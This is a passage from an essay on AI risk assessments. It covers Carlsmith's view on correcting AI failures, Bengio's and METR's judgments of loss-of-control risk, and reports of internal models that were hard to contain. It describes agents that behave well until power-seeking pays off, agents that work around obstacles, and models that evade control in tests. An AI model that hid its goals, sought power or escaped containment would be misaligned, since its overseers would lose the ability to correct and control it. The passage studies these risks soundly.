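Carlsmith's view of correction falls between these positions. He expected failures to lead to recalls, new laws and market changes, and he noted that people have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents led several countries to use less nuclear power, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning. But he also wrote that correction could fail if AI systems improve so quickly that people have less time to learn from each failure. It could also fail because an agent with long-term goals might behave well for years, until seeking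 power was worth the risk of getting caught. The pauses and restrictions that followed this summer's incidents are the kind of response he hoped for, but those agents had made little effort to hide from people.

### How dangerous the newest models are

The remaining disagreement is about systems that already exist. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They said this would require a combination of sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that provided the opportunity. They thought current systems lacked the capabilities, because agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

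That description was out of date by July, when agents worked for days and repeatedly found ways around obstacles. The judgement may still have been right, since no agent could keep its access once people revoked it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated August, repeats that capabilities are insufficient, but it cites the February report for this, so it adds little new evidence.

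METR returned to the question in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

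Anthropic and METR agreed on the level of risk but not on how well the evidence supported it. The difference matters because capabilities are growing. If a model is safe because of its training, a more capable successor with the same training might be safe too, but any protection that depends on a model not being good enough at causing harm disappears as models improve.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models far more capable than anything on the market, which had been hard, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep such models for internal use, offer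 narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as Cotra's route to a takeover from inside an AI company would also suggest.

The anonymous sources had unusually good access, but outsiders can do little to check what they said. "Many" is imprecise, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The story also doesn't contradict METR, whose conclusion applied to the risk as of July, because the models that alarmed the staff may be newer or more capable. Whether their fears are justified depends on the results of the internal tests, which neither company has published in full.
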